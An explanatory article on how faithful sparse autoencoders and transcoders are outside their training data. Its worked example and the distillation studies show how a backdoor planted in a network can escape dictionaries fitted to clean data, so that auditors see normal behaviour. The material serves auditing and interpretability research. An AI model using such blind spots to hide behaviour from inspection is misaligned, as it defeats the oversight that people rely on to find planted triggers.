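# How faithful sparse autoencoders and transcoders are outside the data they were trained on

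## What do sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn, and from what data?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train to imitate one part of a larger one, usually a language model, in a form people can inspect. They are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute internally and how. Both express the larger model's internal numbers as a sum of a few learned directions, and researchers hope each direction stands for something a person could name, such as a surname or a year. Both are commonly called dictionaries.

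Researchers train a dictionary by running the larger model on a body of text, recording its internal activations, and fitting the dictionary only to those recordings. This leaves open how well the dictionary works on inputs the recordings did not cover. The question matters most to people who want to use dictionaries to find hidden behaviour in a model, since ordinary text may never elicit that behaviour.

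### Many concepts, few neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) lays out the standard picture, in which each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a plain network of artificial neurons, then works on each token separately. Each sublayer adds its result to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vectors at all these points for a given input are the model's activations.

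A single neuron responds to many unrelated concepts, so reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis, give the likely reason: training pushes models to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. The model then has to spread each concept across many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any one token, so overlapping concepts rarely interfere with each other. A dictionary is an attempt to undo superposition by giving each concept its own unit.

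### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $n$ entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) processes it in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The middle vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. In the collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, $M$ runs from about 16,000 to about a million. Each entry belongs to one latent, the learned unit of the dictionary. The latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active and how strongly, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that it adds to the output. (Many papers say "feature" for this unit. Lieberum and colleagues keep that word for the concepts the model itself may represent, which is a useful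 habit, because whether the two coincide is often the thing in dispute.)

The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $f(x)$ from going negative and helps make most of them zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes everything negative. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries, and JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

Training then adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

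$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a sparsity penalty, either the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 norm) or the number of active latents (the so-called L0 norm), and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. Without a penalty or a hard limit like TopK's, a wide SAE could copy its input with zero error without explaining anything about it.

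A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the vector $x$ that goes into an MLP sublayer and has to produce the vector that comes out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

where $z(x)$ holds the activations of the transcoder's latents. Some versions add a direct linear path from input to output, so that no latents go to waste on the part of the layer that is linear anyway. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call these skip transcoders and trained them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

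Changing the target also changes what the network has to learn. An SAE has to reproduce its input, so the correct output is known for any vector, even one that nobody has ever recorded. When an SAE fails on a strange input, it fails because it lacks the directions to describe what is there. A transcoder has to compute what the layer would have done, and it can learn this only from the input-output pairs in its training data. Researchers can use an SAE to describe what is present at one point in the model, and a transcoder to describe a step in the computation.

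That account is attractive because part of it doesn't depend on the input. Along the direct path between a latent in an early transcoder and one in a later transcoder, the early latent's influence is its current activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. Dunefsky and colleagues computed these numbers from the weights and used them to work out what latents do before looking at any text. One latent in GPT-2 small turned out to respond to semicolons inside citations. They found no evidence that transcoder latents were harder to interpret than SAE latents. Judging 50 random latents of each kind blind, they found 41 of the transcoder's interpretable and 38 of the SAE's.

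Still, these fixed numbers are facts about the transcoder. They apply to the original model on all inputs only if the transcoder matches the original on all inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues make their claim for "sufficiently faithful" transcoders, so much depends on how anyone establishes that a transcoder is faithful enough.

### What the usual scores measure

Researchers grade dictionaries with three main numbers. An invented example shows how each works.

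L0 measures sparsity. If 40, 60 and 80 latents are active on three test tokens, the mean L0 is 60.

Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. Suppose the dictionary's mean squared error is 10, and that always guessing the dataset's average vector would give an error of 50. The unexplained fraction is 10/50, or 20%, so the explained variance is 80%.

Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction errors worsen the model's predictions. Researchers replace the layer's output with the reconstruction as the model runs, then measure the cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for bad next-token predictions. Lower is better. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 5.0 when the layer's output is replaced by its average, and 3.1 when it is replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction. The dictionary has recovered (5.0 − 3.1)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 95%, of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues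 instead report the increase in loss over the intact model, which is 0.1 in this example.

SAEs with similar unexplained variance can raise the model's loss by different amounts. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same unexplained variance wherever in a layer they placed their SAEs, but the loss rose more when the SAE was on the residual stream. They suspect this is because everything later in the model depends on that one vector. They also say that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE, and McDougall and colleagues repeat the sentence a year later.

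Each of these numbers is an average over a chosen dataset, usually text of the same kind that the dictionary was trained on. Both Gemma Scope papers evaluate this way by default. So does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and uses 90% of a sample of educational web pages for training and the other 10% for evaluation. Testing on held-out text can reveal that a dictionary has merely memorised its examples, but not that it fails on a kind of text missing from both portions. It measures the in-distribution error, which is the average reconstruction error on inputs sampled in the same way as the training data. An input is out of distribution if inputs of its kind are absent from the training data or very rare in it.

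An SAE's measured faithfulness depends on the text used to test it. Lieberum and colleagues ran their SAEs on separate portions of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and measured the added loss on each. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They think the poor result on Europarl is probably because the training text was mostly English. A published score is therefore incomplete without the name of the test dataset.

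### Replacing a whole model's MLPs

One transcoder covers one layer. To follow a computation from the prompt to the answer, a researcher needs all the layers at once, and separate transcoders make for long-winded explanations, because models often strengthen the same concept layer after layer and each transcoder lists it again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder to avoid this. Its latents take their input at one layer but may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

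$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents at layer $\ell'$. The loss is again squared error plus a sparsity penalty, summed over the layers. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version folded them into latents at layer 1. (Whether the original model also does it in one step is another matter.)

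A replacement model substitutes a transcoder's reconstruction for every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. This is a hard test because errors accumulate. By the middle layers, the transcoder is working on vectors that its own earlier errors have distorted, and its training data contained nothing like them. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model built from it gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded easier prompts by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

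When studying a single prompt, researchers can correct for the reconstruction error. At each layer and token, they subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The resulting local replacement model matches every activation and output of the original model exactly.

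The match is exact because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses, so even a worthless transcoder would produce an exact match. The analysis doesn't trace any inputs to the error nodes or explain them, and they have to be recomputed for each new prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

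### Three datasets that are easy to confuse

"Training data" can mean the data used to train the underlying model or the text that the dictionary's makers ran through the finished model to train the dictionary. The inputs the model receives in use are a third set of data.

The data used to train a sparse autoencoder or transcoder (a "dictionary") can differ from the data used to train the model it describes. The Gemma 2 dictionaries were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation of the model. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took dictionaries trained on pretraining text and finetuned them on conversations that paired prompts from public datasets with the models' own replies. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens of pretraining text for their research model, which had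 been trained only on such text. For the largest dictionary of the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used about 16 billion tokens of mixed pretraining and finetuning data.

The text used to train a dictionary can be of a kind the model was never trained on. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes SAEs trained on instruction-following text for Pythia, a family of models that had no instruction training, and warns that unsuitable data can fill a dictionary with "fake features" that misrepresent the model. The dictionary's text can also fail to activate something the model learned in training.

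The clearest example of that opposite case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Inputs without the trigger are clean data. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. They stamped the trigger, a small black diamond, in the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled all of those images "9". The network should then read a stamped photograph of a 4 as a 9.

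An auditor who doesn't know about the diamond might fit a dictionary to this network using ordinary photographs. The dictionary's training data would then lack the trigger, even though the network's training data included it. Once the network is in use, the attacker can present the trigger at any time. The auditor would compute every score on clean data, which doesn't activate the backdoor.

### Three ways to match

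Saying that a dictionary "matches" the original network can mean that their outputs agree on the kind of data the dictionary was trained on, that their outputs agree on all inputs, or that they compute those outputs in the same way. For example, suppose the original function returns the absolute value of a number by checking its sign and flipping it if the number is negative. A copy fitted only to positive numbers might return its input unchanged. This copy matches the original on every positive number, but at −3 it returns −3 instead of 3. Another copy squares the number and takes the square root, so it matches the original on all inputs but computes the outputs differently.

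The usual scores for a dictionary measure its agreement with the network on familiar data. No real network is tested on every input, so global fidelity here means agreement over a stated, wide set of inputs that is not tied to the training data. Mechanistic faithfulness means performing the same computation as the network. It is the strongest of these demands, and agreement of outputs does not establish it, however wide the set of inputs.

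Ameisen and colleagues write that even with zero error on its training distribution, their transcoder might have learned "a fundamentally different input/output function" and might make large errors on other data. They hope that broad training data and the need to match every layer, not just the final output, make this less likely, but they don't guarantee it. Instead, they check afterwards by perturbing an activation in both the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the downstream effects.

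## Why can a mechanism that is inactive in the training data be missed altogether?

A layer small enough to work out by hand shows how a transcoder can fit its training data perfectly and still leave out part of what the layer does. The layer reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs

$$y = x_1\,u + 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The first term is the layer's ordinary work. The second is a backdoor, which adds nothing until $x_2$ rises above 0.5. On clean data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is always 0, so the output is just $x_1 u$. The trigger sets $x_2$ to 1, and the layer then adds $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ units of $v$.

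### A perfect score on clean data

Take a transcoder with a single latent:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b), \qquad \hat{y} = z\,d$$

With $w_1 = 1$, $b = 0$ and $d = u$, it outputs $x_1 u$ on every clean input with zero error. (This ignores the sparsity penalty, which would shrink $z$ a little.) The value of $w_2$ makes no difference, because $x_2$ is 0 on these inputs.

Training can't settle the value of $w_2$ either. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. While the latent is active, the slope for $w_2$ is

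$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\|\hat{y} - y\|^2 = 2\,\big((\hat{y} - y)\cdot d\big)\,x_2$$

The last factor is 0 on every clean example, so the gradient is 0 at every training step and the weight keeps its arbitrary initial value.

When the trigger is present, the layer outputs $x_1 u + 2.5v$. If $w_2$ started at 0, the transcoder still outputs $x_1 u$, so the squared error is $2.5^2 = 6.25$. (Any other starting value can increase this error by as much as $w_2^2$, because the latent then also writes the wrong amount of $u$.) The error is almost 19 times the mean squared size of the clean output, which is the average of $x_1^2$, or 1/3.

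Even if the evaluation data contained the trigger once in every million inputs, the mean squared error would rise only from 0 to 0.00000625, and the explained variance would fall from 100% to about 99.99%. Nobody would notice this change in a real dictionary, whose ordinary errors are thousands of times larger.

Adding latents doesn't help while $x_2$ stays at 0. A spare latent that is inactive on all clean inputs gets no gradient. If a latent is active on clean inputs and its output has a component along $v$, the gradient removes that component, because the clean targets contain none.

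### Weights that training never touches

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) uses the term "frozen subspace" for the set of directions, like that of $w_2$, in which the gradient is zero and the network never learns. The paper counts this as a benefit, because very large networks have many such directions and not learning in them protects against overfitting. That benefit applies to test data that resembles the training data.

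The starting values left in the frozen subspace can also cause errors. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that decays them, and tests it on linear networks with 300 hidden units and only 150 training examples. It eventually did as well as a model with the frozen weights removed by hand. In the example above, such an algorithm would bring $w_2$ to 0. This would remove the arbitrary part of the error but leave the 6.25, because decaying a weight cannot teach the model a direction that was absent from the training data.

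*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) considers linear networks trained with one input bit fixed at 1 and then tested on inputs where it varies. It gives a heuristic argument that, with small starting weights, the error on unseen inputs approaches the bit's "Boolean influence", a measure of how much the correct output depends on that bit. The network therefore misses roughly everything that the bit contributes to the output. Because the bit is fixed at 1 and not 0, its weight does receive a gradient. But *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) points out that the bias receives the same gradient, so the difference between the two never changes and the weight learns nothing about what the bit does.

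The transcoder still misses the backdoor if $x_2$ varies slightly on clean text. Activations in a real model are seldom exactly 0, and because concepts overlap, $x_2$ might range between 0 and 0.4. Then $w_2$ does get a gradient, but the layer's output doesn't depend on $x_2$ below 0.5, so training drives $w_2$ to 0. The transcoder learns from many examples that $x_2$ doesn't matter. The threshold causes this failure: if the second term were $5x_2 v$, the same small variation would change the layer's output, and a transcoder with a spare latent could learn the term from clean data and extrapolate correctly to $x_2 = 1$.

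### The same output, given to a sparse autoencoder

We can also fit an SAE with one latent to this layer's output $y$. On clean data, every $y$ is a multiple of $u$, so the latent learns $u$ and the error is again zero. The SAE has no latent for $v$, and the encoder's weight along $v$ stays at its starting value for the same reason that $w_2$ did. If that weight started at 0, then with the trigger the SAE receives $x_1 u + 2.5v$ and returns $x_1 u$, so the squared error is 6.25, as it was for the transcoder.

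But an SAE's input is also its target, so subtracting the reconstruction from the input leaves a residual of $2.5v$, the missing direction at full strength, even though the SAE has no latent for $v$. A transcoder's input, the pair $(x_1, x_2)$, does not contain $v$. The original layer creates $v$ by a rule that the transcoder lacks. To recover $2.5v$, the analyst has to run the original layer on the same input and subtract the transcoder's output from the layer's, as with error nodes.

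This matters most when the transcoder stands in for the layer. In a replacement model without error nodes, nothing produces $v$, later layers have nothing to react to, and the backdoor is gone. An auditor who happened to try the right trigger on the replacement model would see normal behaviour and might clear the original. The fixed weights between latents are no help either, since none of them involves $v$. Analysts usually read an SAE while the original model runs untouched, so the backdoor still operates and its effect is in the recorded activations. (An SAE whose reconstruction replaces the activation would drop $v$ as well.)

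The SAE's advantage is limited because there is no residual to examine until someone presents the trigger. Whether a large residual would be a usable alarm is a separate question. The residual also shows only what the layer wrote, not that $x_2 > 0.5$ caused it.

### Mechanisms that are rare

A mechanism may also be active in the training data, but only now and then. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, has strength $a$ when present, and has a direction to itself. A latent that takes the value $z$ on those tokens gives a loss there of

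$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Setting the derivative $-2(a - z) + \lambda$ to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. So the latent settles a little below the true strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions the same effect: the L1 penalty rewards smaller latent values even when the same latents stay active. Putting this $z$ back into the loss gives

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{4} + \lambda\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right) = \lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

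Without the latent, $z$ is 0 and the loss is $a^2$. The latent therefore saves $a^2 - \lambda a + \lambda^2/4 = (a - \lambda/2)^2$ on each token where the concept occurs. Averaged over all tokens, the saving is

$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

This is positive for every $p$ above zero, as long as $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. The penalty prevents weak concepts from getting a latent, but a strong concept justifies one however rare it is, provided that a latent is free and there is enough data to train it.

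Latents are limited in number, so concepts compete for them. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for the backdoor, which has strength 2.5 and occurs once per million tokens, would reduce the loss by about 0.000006. A latent for an ordinary concept a fifth as strong that occurs once per thousand tokens would reduce it by about 0.0002, more than 30 times as much. If only one latent is left, using it for the weaker, more common concept gives the lowest loss.

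Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as an allocation problem of this kind. If every concept is a single direction of equal strength, the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts. They also consider concepts that vary along a curve or surface, which they call feature manifolds. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a common manifold with more latents, each active on a smaller part of it, which leaves fewer latents for rare concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. On toy manifolds where the concept's strength also varied, extra latents soon stopped helping, so the problem may be mild.

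The calculation assumes that concepts don't overlap. When they do, an SAE can lose a concept in other ways too. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues) finds in a theoretical analysis that SAE training generally shrinks some of the true features, sometimes to nothing, unless each of them is active extremely rarely. Rarity therefore also helps, because rare concepts seldom interfere with one another. But rare concepts are still at a disadvantage in the competition for latents, and they have fewer training examples.

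Examples are easy to count. A training run of 400 million tokens, far smaller than those behind the Gemma 2 dictionaries, would contain a concept this often:

| How often the concept occurs | Expected sightings | Chance of no sightings |
|---|---|---|
| once in 1,000 tokens | 400,000 | practically 0 |
| once in 1 million | 400 | practically 0 |
| once in 100 million | 4 | 2% |
| once in 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% |

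(The last column assumes that sightings are independent.)

A few examples of a concept are not enough to train a latent for it. The average gradient for a latent is proportional to $p$, as the saving is, so under plain gradient descent a concept that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many steps to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this slowdown and corrects for it by rescaling the updates so that rare and common features learn at the same local rate. It also replaces the encoder with a search for the best latents on each input. At a width of 524,000 latents, this method needed about 6 million tokens to match Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion, in a test of how well latents pick out known concepts. This suggests that current dictionaries learn much less from their data than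 they could. The method can't help with a concept that never appears in the training data, because there is no gradient to rescale.

The effect also occurs outside language. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a vision model's representations of bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, and attributes this to how few of the photographs show them. Frequency also affects whether repeated training runs learn the same latents. In experiments on synthetic data, *Position* (2025), which argues for more attention to consistency between training runs, found that frequency and dictionary size together determined which features the SAE learned reproducibly. A rare concept learned in one run may therefore be missing from another.

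### Which concepts got a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known measurement of this on a language model in commercial use is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and gave the model a prompt naming each one. For each prompt, they had a model write explanations of the five most active latents, and a human rater judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. They then compared the results with how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the SAEs' training data.

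The SAEs almost always had a latent for elements mentioned frequently, but not for those with few or no mentions. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the cut-off was similar across the four categories. An SAE became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by its number of live latents (those that still activate). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents out of 34 million, so its cut-off was a little below one in 12 million. Templeton and colleagues conclude that representing a concept found once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If training an SAE requires a fixed number of examples of each concept, the amount of data needed also grows in proportion to the number of latents.

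Dead latents make the usable dictionary much smaller than its nominal size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. A latent that stops activating gets little training signal, so it tends to stay dead. However, the count depends on how researchers define "dead". Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that definition, a working latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead.

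The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* were trained on a mixture of text very similar to the model's own training data, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. This makes it hard to say whether a latent is missing because the SAE saw too few examples or because the model never learned the concept well. Claude 3 Sonnet had clearly learned the London boroughs, since it could list them all and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

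Other latents can together carry the information that a missing latent would have represented. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. This is less likely to help with a backdoor, because an attacker can pick a trigger and a response that are unrelated to each other and to any common concept.

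A researcher can also change $p$ by changing the data. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, responds to the once-in-a-billion estimate by arguing that SAEs find the features of whatever dataset they are trained on, giving the example of an SAE trained only on chess data. This is a good answer for chess, where anyone can collect more games, but it doesn't help with an unknown trigger, because nobody knows which text to add.

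### Students of a backdoored teacher

Researchers had seen a similar omission in knowledge distillation, where one network (the student) is trained to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger network (the teacher). Like a transcoder, the student learns only from its training inputs.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, planted ten different backdoors in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained students of these teachers on different kinds of images. Some students saw 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Others saw synthetic images, generated in a way that looks for disagreement between student and teacher, or patches cut from one large picture that had nothing to do with the task. The attack success rate is the share of test images carrying the trigger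 that a network puts in the attacker's chosen class. For two of the backdoors it came out like this:

| Backdoor trigger | Teacher | Student, clean photographs | Student, synthetic images | Student, picture patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark over the image | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Small grid in a corner | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% | 99.6% |

The backdoor did not transfer to students trained on clean photographs. Its success rate stayed below 20% for all ten triggers, and ordinary mistakes may account for some of that, since these students classified only about three quarters of the normal test images correctly. The synthetic images and the patches often did transfer the backdoor. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten triggers kept a success rate above 90%. However, some triggers that were spread thinly over the whole image scored close to zero with synthetic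 images, and with a deeper teacher even the corner grid fell to 4.6%.

The patches are the surprising case because nobody had added a trigger to them. Hong and colleagues suggest that odd images, on which the teacher is unsure, partly activate the same neurons as the trigger. To check this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered images from its outputs on clean ones, then applied it to the outputs on the patches. The classifier labelled patches as triggered three to four times as often for a backdoor that had transferred as for one that had not. They found no clear pattern for synthetic images and leave the explanation for those open.

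The same thing can happen in the worked example. An odd training input might push $x_2$ to 0.7 without containing the trigger. The layer would then add $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ unit of $v$, which would give a transcoder with a spare latent an example of the mechanism to learn from. Learning the mechanism depends on its being active somewhere in the training data, which can happen without the trigger.

The parallel is imperfect, because these students were small image classifiers that had to match only their teacher's final outputs, with no sparsity penalty. The aims are also opposite. Someone trying to get a safe student wants clean distillation to remove the backdoor, but an auditor needs the copy to include it, and a copy fitted to clean data may never have had it.

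## How does error on the training data relate to error on all inputs?

A low error on the training data limits the error on other inputs if the training data contain those inputs often enough. Clean data don't meet this condition for inputs with a backdoor trigger, because they lack the trigger by definition. A low training error also limits the error on other inputs if the original and the copy both belong to a family of functions in which any two that agree in one region must agree everywhere. Ordinary dictionaries don't belong to such a family.

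### A bound that depends on frequency

Let $e(x)$ be the squared difference between the original's output and the dictionary's on input $x$. Let $P$ be the distribution of the dictionary's training data and $Q$ some other distribution, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities they give to $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] = \sum_x q(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x) \;\le\; \left(\max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)\mathbb{E}_P[e]$$

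The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one. If no input is more than ten times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, the mean error under $Q$ is at most ten times the mean error under $P$.

The fraction $q(x)/p(x)$ is the density ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate a model's error on new data by reweighting old data. But *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much work on reweighting assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the researcher knows it exactly. Neither assumption is safe for text, because nobody can calculate exactly how probable a given document is in a web crawl.

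If $Q$ has inputs that $P$ lacks, then $p(x)$ is 0 for them, so the ratio has no finite value and the bound does not limit the error. Those inputs contribute nothing to $\mathbb{E}_P[e]$, so the error on them could be any size, whatever the value of $\mathbb{E}_P[e]$.

Suppose that a fraction $t$ of the training inputs contain a trigger, and that we want to know the mean error on a new set of inputs that all contain it. Triggered inputs are $1/t$ times as common in the new set, so the mean error is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[e]/t$. For the backdoored layer in the previous section, the mean error equals this bound, because all of the transcoder's error comes from triggered inputs. No tighter bound is therefore possible without further assumptions about the functions.

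A real dictionary also makes ordinary errors. If its mean error is 0.05 and one input in a million contains the trigger, the upper bound on its mean error on triggered inputs is 50,000. A dictionary would satisfy that bound with or without the backdoor.

The bound also requires the true mean under $P$, but researchers only have an estimate from a test set. If the test set contains no trigger, the measured error of that transcoder is 0, and multiplying it by $1/t$ still gives 0.

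### Quadratic layers, where low error can carry over

Things are better when the original and the copy are both bilinear layers. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element, so each of its outputs is a quadratic polynomial. (The copy has to be bilinear too. A standard transcoder isn't, because its encoder contains a ReLU or a threshold.)

The difference between two quadratics is again a quadratic. Put a 1 in front of the input, $\tilde{x} = (1, x_1, \dots, x_d)$, so that constant and linear terms fit the same formula. The difference in output $k$ is then

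$$\delta_k(x) = \sum_{i,j} D_{kij}\,\tilde{x}_i\,\tilde{x}_j$$

where the tensor $D$ holds the differences between the coefficients. Squaring this, adding up the outputs and averaging over the training data gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[e] = \sum_k \sum_{i,j,l,m} D_{kij}\,D_{klm}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde{x}_i\,\tilde{x}_j\,\tilde{x}_l\,\tilde{x}_m]$$

The training data affect the error only through the averages on the right, which are the moments of the data up to the fourth. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive this form for the average product of two models' outputs. Replacing both models with the difference between them gives the average squared error.

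If $v(x)$ lists the distinct products $1, x_i, x_i x_j$, and $a_k$ lists the coefficients of $\delta_k$, the error becomes $\sum_k a_k^\top M a_k$, where $M = \mathbb{E}_P[v(x)v(x)^\top]$ is the moment matrix. Lasserre and Pauwels (2016), in *Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial*, state that $M$ is positive definite unless all the data lie where some nonzero polynomial of degree at most two equals zero. When $M$ is positive definite, every nonzero set of coefficients produces a positive error. Zero error on the training data then forces $D$ to be zero, so the two layers agree on every input, including inputs that $P$ never produces.

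If the condition fails, some combinations of coefficients have zero moment, so the training data don't determine them. For example, with two inputs there are six coefficients, for $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. If $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data, the data determine only the coefficients for $1$, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$.

The training data can also leave the effect of a combination of familiar inputs undetermined. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each vary widely in the training data but are never nonzero together. Then $x_1x_2$ is always 0 there and the data don't determine its coefficient, so a backdoor that needs both signals at once goes unnoticed. Lasserre and Pauwels mention fraud as an example, since a dishonest act may consist of several actions that are each reasonable on their own.

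### How much a small error can grow

In practice, a moment is more often tiny than exactly zero. Suppose the copy leaves out a single term $c\,x_2^2$, so that $e(x) = c^2x_2^4$. If $x_2$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s$, the average of $x_2^4$ is $3s^2$, so the mean error is $3c^2s^2$. If the variance is 0.01 in the training data, the mean error there is $0.0003c^2$. On inputs where the variance is 1, the mean error is $3c^2$, which is 10,000 times as large. A mean error of 0.01 on the training data could therefore accompany a mean error of 100 on those inputs.

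Still, knowing that the difference is quadratic guarantees a finite factor. The density ratio can't provide one here, because for these two Gaussians it is $0.1\,e^{49.5x_2^2}$, which is about $3 \times 10^{20}$ at $x_2 = 1$ and grows without bound as $|x_2|$ increases.

There is also a limit for each single input. When $M$ is positive definite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$e(x) \le K(x)\,\mathbb{E}_P[e], \qquad K(x) = v(x)^\top M^{-1} v(x)$$

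Lasserre and Pauwels use the polynomial $K$ (the reciprocal of the Christoffel function) to measure how unusual a data point is. They used it to detect intrusions in network traffic records about as well as methods built for that purpose. $K$ tends to be larger for isolated points, and its average over the training data equals the number of coefficients. With one Gaussian input of variance 0.01, $K$ is about 5,000 at $x = 1$, so the squared error there is at most about 5,000 times the training average.

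The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, and a missing term of degree $n$ grows by a factor of $100^n$ between the same two variances. This factor is $10^8$ for two layers (degree 4) and $10^{16}$ for three (degree 8). *Cost Trade-offs in Matrix Inversion Updates for Streaming Outlier Detection* (2026) cites the general result that $K$ grows at least exponentially with the degree outside the region the data occupy, and at most polynomially inside it.

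*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) reports a related effect in networks with squared activations trained to learn quadratic functions. Two-layer networks did well outside the training range, but four-layer networks, which can also represent higher-degree polynomials, did not.

### How many coefficients the data must determine

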